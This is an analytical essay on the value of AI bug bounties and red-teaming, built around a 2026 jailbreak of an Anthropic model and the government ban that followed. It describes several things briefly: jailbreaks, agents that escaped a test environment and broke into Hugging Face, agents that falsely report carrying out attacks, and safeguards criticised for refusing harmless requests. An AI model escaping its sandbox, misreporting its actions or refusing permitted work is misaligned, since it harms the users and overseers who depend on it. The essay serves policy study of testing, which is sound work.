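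Whether the rare human find is worth $30,000 depends on who else could make it. If attackers use tools like the developer's, they will probably miss the same flaws, so reporting one of those flaws protects against fewer people. For example, if 95 of 100 attackers rely entirely on such tools, only the other five might find a flaw that takes human skill to discover. Those five may be the most dangerous, though, and the tools keep improving. OpenAI considers some open-weight models only a few months behind the best ones at cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). A cheap automated search might therefore be enough next year to find a flaw that only an expert can find now.

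OpenAI has so far raised rewards while automating more of its own search for flaws. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical security flaws more than quadrupled on average. This is consistent with flaws found by people becoming rarer and more valuable. But OpenAI may also have wanted to attract testers from other companies' bounties, or to reassure customers after the summer's security incidents.

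Automation can also make bounties cheaper to run. OpenAI's Codex Security tool can sort bounty reports and draft fixes, according to The Decoder. A developer that spends less on checking each report has less reason to keep out newcomers.

The same tools can overwhelm a small team with reports, as happened to curl. The project has since joined an OpenAI programme that uses AI to find flaws in open-source software. A human security engineer checks every finding before it reaches the maintainers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The programme's first five days produced hundreds of issues but only dozens of accepted repairs. For a project like curl, it may be more useful to fund the checking of reports than the search for more flaws.

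### Which method suits which flaw

A prize works best when the developer can define success in advance and let outsiders attack the real target. These conditions exclude a lot of testing, as OpenAI's public safety bounty shows. A qualifying flaw must affect an active product and have a clear fix, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. Testers may attack only accounts they own, and OpenAI won't pay for general product suggestions.

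| Kind of flaw | Method that suits it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak of a released model | Bounty, with vetted testers for dangerous subjects | The developer can set a fixed test |
| Hijacked agent | Automated attacks, with contests as a check | Computers can make and score many attempts |
| Ordinary software flaw | Automated search and a bounty | Agents and people miss different flaws |
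| Unfamiliar risk | Contracted experts | Nobody has yet defined what to look for |
| Dangerous ability behind the safeguards | Vetted experts or government institutes | Testers may need a model without safeguards |
| False reports or unauthorised actions by an agent | In-house tests | The developer has to compare rates over many tasks |
| Behaviour in training or internal use | In-house monitoring, with outside reviewers | The public has no access |

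Automated attacks need a good success test too. *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on automated red-teaming services, points out that an agent may appear to obey an attack without carrying out the action, or do harm that its reply doesn't mention. An agent might claim to have sent a customer's details to a stranger when it sent nothing, and a test based only on the reply would count this as a success. Nasr and colleagues found that their automated attacker sometimes earned high scores without breaking the defence, so they checked the successful attacks by hand.

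*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares instructions for human testers with those for AI agents. It finds that people can turn a general description of a risk into a plan of attack, while agents need detailed directions. But agents can test any interface, and people mostly work with simple ones. An expert could therefore find a new kind of weakness, and an agent could then look for it in thousands of places.

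Neither helps much if nobody is testing the place where the problem occurs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security reports that they combined several weaknesses, including unknown software flaws and passwords or keys that had leaked online. A bounty hunter might have found and reported some of these weaknesses individually. But the public couldn't have reported that the agents were working together to get out, because it couldn't watch the test.

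Prizes could cover a small part of this area if a developer built a copy of its test environment, without real data or connections, and paid outsiders to find ways out. That would test how secure the environment is, but not whether a model in training would try to escape it. To study that, outsiders would need access to the training runs and their records, which a developer is more likely to give to a few contracted reviewers than to everyone who enters a contest.

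## What finding a flaw before release is worth

A missed flaw can cost a developer far more than any prize. In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 for about 18 days because of a jailbreak it considered minor. Testers had just spent about 1,000 hours on a bounty for very similar safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The case gives a rough idea of how much a missed flaw can cost, but it is much weaker evidence that a better bounty would have prevented the loss.

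### What testers found before the launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so the company gives only a small group of trusted organisations access to it. Fable 5 was for everyone, and its hacking-related requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

In its 9 June launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic said that an outside bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". Most of that testing was on Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with Fable 5, Anthropic and Gray Swan ran the bounty in two parts. In the public part, testers attacked Opus 4.8 behind safeguards like Fable's. By 5 June they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic thinks took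 on the order of 1,000 hours, and had found two narrow jailbreaks. Both worked on simpler tasks that defenders also have reason to do.

The private part covered Fable 5 itself. Testers made 2,000 submissions and found nothing. If each submission took as long as a public attempt, that was only about 20 hours of testing, though a submission may well have taken longer. Anthropic worried that testers would lose interest in such a hard task, so it then started paying them by the hour.

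Unlike real attackers, testers in both groups couldn't automate their attacks heavily or go back a step in a conversation after the safeguards blocked them.

Other testers got further. The UK AI Security Institute got answers to individual hacking questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, got Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser despite Fable's safeguards, but spent five days adapting its method to the launch version. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of its tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

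When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic knew that narrow jailbreaks were possible. It said so publicly and argued that no developer can currently prevent all of them.

### From launch to ban in three days

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the jailbreak that caused the trouble. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers told Anthropic about it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

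On 12 June the government told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. An official said the government had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar every foreign national from using either model. The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that night.

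The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted its export controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with a stricter classifier. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter from the Commerce Secretary quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

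### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

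Anthropic also objected to the principle, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a product that hundreds of millions of people can use. It said that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and largely agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the model for the kind of help defenders need, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. Anthropic gave her the report, but she is still a more independent judge than the company.

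The order didn't explain the danger. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government said the jailbreak gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. An official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking also blamed Anthropic's attitude, and said the ban would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

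The two sides already distrusted each other. Herrera and Nolan describe an earlier fight over military use of Anthropic's models, and a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users after the government approved the list. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may therefore have prompted the ban without being its main cause. In that case, finding it earlier might only have delayed the confrontation.

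Others claimed to have broken Fable 5 too. Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that some of the answers didn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general public information, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. 0DIN, which runs a bounty for AI flaws, claims it had 11 jailbreaks before Amazon's became public, but it has a commercial interest in saying so. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

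### Would a wider scope have caught it?

The bounty accepted narrow jailbreaks as well as universal ones, so its scope was limited more by the tasks it set. Anthropic asked testers for clearly offensive work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, writing ransomware or compromising a target system, whereas Amazon's researchers mostly got the model to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic classes finding vulnerabilities as low-risk when other models can find the same ones, although its classifiers still block a lot of it as a precaution.

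Anthropic could have added such tasks to the bounty. But if Anthropic is right that other models could do the same, Amazon's finding would have scored zero on Anthropic's draft severity scale. A bounty that set rewards by this scale would have given testers little reason to report the finding and Anthropic little reason to act on it.

Paying for every harmless request that gets past a cautious filter would also be expensive. If 2,000 people each sent in one example and each report took two hours to check, at $100 an hour, checking alone would cost $400,000.

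A cheaper option would be to pay a small fixed amount for technically minor findings that might still alarm a government or a large customer. The developer could show officials a selection of these before launch, with evidence that older models can do the same things. This might not have saved Fable 5, because the US government had already helped to test its safeguards. But it would at least have forced a discussion, before millions of people were using the model, about which jailbreaks were acceptable.

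Responding faster might have helped more than searching more widely. Amazon reported the jailbreak to Anthropic, and if the government's account is accurate, officials were angry partly because Anthropic dismissed it. Anthropic has since said it is creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports 24 hours a day. Such a team could have helped in June, even though no bounty hunter had found the flaw.

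### A formula for the value of testing

A developer can use a simple formula to estimate what a prize programme is worth before a launch:

net value = q × s × d × r × L − C − D

| Input | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that a serious flaw exists and would surface after release | 0.3 |
| s | Chance that the flaw is within the programme's scope | 0.5 |
| d | Chance that the programme finds it first, if it is in scope | 0.2 |
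| r | Share of the loss that an early find avoids | 0.8 |
| L | Loss if the flaw surfaces after release | $23 million |
| C | Cost of the programme | See below |
| D | Cost of any delay to the launch | See below |

"Serious" here means expensive for the developer, since Amazon's finding was expensive whether or not it was dangerous. The first four values are guesses. The loss is loosely based on the Fable 5 suspension. Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $47 billion a year in May 2026, or roughly $2.3 billion every 18 days. If the suspension cost it 1% of that $2.3 billion, the loss was about $23 million.

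Multiplying the first four inputs gives 0.024, so the programme would save Anthropic about $560,000 on average, before subtracting the programme's costs. If the suspension cost 10% of revenue, the saving would be about $5.6 million.

For direct sales, 1% may be more accurate. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and Anthropic had included it in subscriptions at no extra cost until 22 June. Customers could also keep using the company's other models. Some may have lost trust and bought less afterwards, but Anthropic's revenue rose by almost half in the following quarter.

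The threat to the company's value was potentially much larger. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors had recently valued it at $965 billion. A lasting fall of 0.1% would have cost its owners $965 million, and the same formula would then give a saving of about $23 million. But Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so any lasting damage from the ban is hard to see.

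### Which input matters most?

Doubling any of the five inputs in the product doubles the saving, but some inputs are more uncertain than others. The table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Input | Low value | Saving | High value | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q: flaw exists and surfaces | 0.1 | $190,000 | 0.6 | $1.1 million |
| s: flaw is in scope | 0.1 | $110,000 | 0.9 | $1.0 million |
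| d: programme finds it first | 0.05 | $140,000 | 0.6 | $1.7 million |
| r: share of loss avoided | 0.5 | $350,000 | 0.95 | $660,000 |
| L: loss | 0.1% of revenue | $56,000 | 10% of revenue | $5.6 million |

The size of the loss matters most because plausible estimates of it vary by a factor of 100. The developer has little control over the loss, especially when it depends on how a government reacts.

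The developer has more control over the chance of finding the flaw, which it can raise by offering a larger reward, inviting more testers or letting them automate their attacks. Widening the scope helps less if the same testers then have more to test. For example, if a wider scope raises s from 0.5 to 0.9 but lowers d from 0.2 to 0.12, the saving rises only from $560,000 to about $600,000.

Fable 5 also shows why r may be lower than a developer expects. If there was a 50% chance that the government would have acted for another reason, r falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the saving falls to $280,000.

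A programme like this might cost about $300,000, with roughly $55,000 going to prizes, as in Anthropic's 2025 public test, and the rest to platform fees and staff time. Anthropic would come out about $260,000 ahead on the original numbers, but would lose about $20,000 with the lower value of r.

### What a delay costs

Delaying the launch could easily wipe out the benefit. If 1% of revenue is at stake, each day without the new model costs Anthropic about $1.3 million, more than twice the expected saving. If the programme delayed every launch by more than about ten hours, it would cost more than it saved. That threshold is the same whatever share of revenue is at stake, because a larger share raises the cost of a delay and a suspension by the same proportion.

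A bounty is much more worthwhile if it delays the launch only when someone finds a serious flaw. In the illustration this happens 3% of the time, so Anthropic could delay the launch by up to about two weeks per find before the costs outweighed the benefits. If half of those flaws would never have surfaced otherwise, the limit would be about one week.

A day's delay probably costs less than a day's suspension, though. Before a launch, nobody has built a product on the model, and many customers will buy access later. A developer can also run a bounty alongside its other tests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so that the bounty doesn't delay the launch.

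### Losses that fall on other people

The formula counts only the developer's losses. Customers also lost money when Fable 5 became unavailable. If 50,000 businesses each lost $1,000 worth of work, the total would be $50 million, more than twice Anthropic's loss at 1% of revenue. The law firm Steptoe warned companies not to let critical work depend on a single model. Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software, and Steptoe notes that a group of security leaders asked the government to lift the ban for that reason. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the ban caused almost all the harm.

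A more serious jailbreak could harm people who have never used the model. In the system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could help people make known chemical or biological weapons and could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It didn't think the model had reached its threshold for help with new kinds of weapon, but found this much harder to judge than it had with earlier models.

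The evidence on hacking is more concrete. In the UK institute's tests, Mythos 5 took over a simulated company network from start to finish in six of ten attempts. The institute concluded that the model could attack a small, poorly protected network once it had access. But the model made only limited progress against a simulated industrial control system, and none of the simulations had people actively defending the network.

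Critics doubt that keeping attackers away from one model makes much difference. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model to lock up a computer with ransomware. He thinks that people or AI will find the software flaws anyway, and that the government should therefore focus on better defences. His argument works well for attacks that many models can help with, but less well for abilities only one model has.

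Turning these assessments of what the model can do into an expected loss takes a lot of guesswork. Suppose a flaw could lead to a $10 billion disaster, and the programme has the same scope, detection rate and share of loss avoided as before. The programme prevents $800,000 of expected harm if the chance of the disaster is one in 1,000, but $8,000 if the chance is one in 100,000. Only the first figure would justify a bigger programme, and nobody can measure such small chances well enough to choose between the two.

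It may be easier to estimate how much a programme must achieve to justify its cost. A $300,000 programme is worthwhile for society if it cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster by at least one in 33,000. That is a very small reduction, but a poorly designed bounty could still achieve nothing.

### Why a developer may spend too little

A developer has too little reason to prevent losses that fall mostly on other people, and competition makes this worse. A week's delay hurts the developer immediately and obviously, while the benefit is avoiding a disaster that probably wouldn't have happened anyway. When a report reveals a weakness in several companies' models, the developer that pays for the report gets only part of the benefit.

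The opposite can also happen. In the case of Fable 5, the ban may have hurt Anthropic far more than the jailbreak could have hurt anyone else. If governments react mainly to flaws that become public, developers may spend too much on embarrassing but harmless ones and too little on dangerous ones that attackers would use quietly.

### Liability and insurance

Liability would make a developer pay for some of the harm to others. If the developer had to cover a tenth of the $10 billion loss in the one-in-1,000 example, the programme would save it another $80,000 on average. That isn't much, and the real saving could be even smaller. A victim would have to prove that the attacker used this model and couldn't have done the same thing without it, and a developer can't pay more than it owns.

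Liability could even discourage testing. If a developer finds a flaw, decides not to fix it and is later sued, its records could help the plaintiff. A law could reduce this problem by treating thorough testing and prompt repairs as evidence of care.

Insurers could reward testing with lower premiums. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of a $100 million claim, an expected cost of $1 million a year. Testing that cuts the chance by a quarter would save the insurer an average of $250,000 a year, and the insurer could pass some of that on to the developer. It would also have a reason to check whether the testing was any good.

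Insurers have few past losses on which to base a price. A single technique might also work on several companies' models, so many clients could claim at once. A $100 million policy would cover only 1% of a $10 billion disaster, so insurance is more useful for moderate losses than for catastrophes.

### Audits and public money

An outside auditor could check claims that customers must take on trust. For Fable 5, the auditor could have reported which model the testers attacked, what they couldn't do, and which narrow jailbreaks remained unfixed at launch. Anthropic disclosed much of this in the system card, but few customers will read a document of more than 300 pages. A short audit summary in a standard format would also make developers easier to compare.

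Governments already pay for some testing. The UK AI Security Institute has about 100 employees and has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Anthropic says US and UK government testers have found universal jailbreaks in its systems, and that it used the results to improve its safeguards. If an institute of that size cost $20 million a year, cutting the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.2 percentage points would make it worth the money.

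A government could also contribute to private bounties, for example by matching a $50,000 reward on the condition that the finder may confidentially warn every affected developer. The matching money would pay for the benefit to other companies' users. Taxpayers might reasonably object to subsidising companies with billions in revenue, so funding the match through a levy on developers might be fairer.

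Public testing works less well if developers fear what the government will do with the results. One person told Axios that the Fable 5 order amounted to a licensing system. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". A company that expects a sudden ban may share as little as possible. Governments and developers could reduce this fear by agreeing in advance on which flaws should stop a release. Anthropic is working on its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google partly for this reason.

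### Does finding a flaw force a delay?

A developer that finds a flaw has to decide whether to release the model anyway. Some developers may prefer not to look, because a flaw they don't know about can't delay a launch. But attackers can find the flaw either way, and a developer that knows about it can at least watch for attacks.

Many flaws found before release don't justify delaying it. Anthropic released Fable 5 with known narrow jailbreaks and relied partly on monitoring to catch people who used them. It also required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, which it said was a real drawback with those customers. A developer could decide before testing starts that a universal jailbreak will stop the launch, while a narrow one that gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools will only lead to extra monitoring. Writing the rule down first will make it harder to abandon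 under commercial pressure.

### Can a clean result do harm?

A bounty that finds nothing may make a developer too confident, because hours of testing with old methods reveal little about how well a system will resist new ones. CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, points out that the UK institute developed a more powerful attack method in February 2026, a month after Anthropic published the clean bounty result for its final classifier system.

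If the bounty in the illustration finds no serious flaw, the estimated chance that one exists should fall only from 30% to about 28%, because the programme would catch just a tenth of such flaws. A developer that cancelled other tests because of that result would probably end up worse off than without the bounty. For Fable 5, Anthropic used government testers, several outside companies and its own automated attacks alongside its bounty.

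### When the fix blocks harmless work

Fable 5's safeguards were already strict at launch. In just under 5% of sessions, they sent part of the conversation to Opus 4.8, including some harmless requests. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", according to Fortune (2026). In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi described the range of blocked biology questions as sometimes comically broad.

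Users had already complained that the model was too restrictive, and the fix for Amazon's jailbreak made this worse for programmers, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* points out. After the model's return, Moussouris argued in a blog post that the industry was still slowing down defenders.

If a stricter filter drives customers away, the lost revenue can quickly exceed the cost of the flaw. Losing 0.05% of a year's revenue would cost Anthropic about $23 million, as much as the suspension costs in the illustration. Sending blocked requests to an older model reduces the loss, because users still get an answer.

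For a minor jailbreak, the best response may be to leave it open and monitor its use. Anthropic didn't really have that choice in June, because officials wanted the jailbreak closed before they would let the model return. A developer that has the choice can first test the proposed fix on a sample of ordinary requests, count how many more are refused, and weigh those extra refusals against the harm it expects the fix to prevent.
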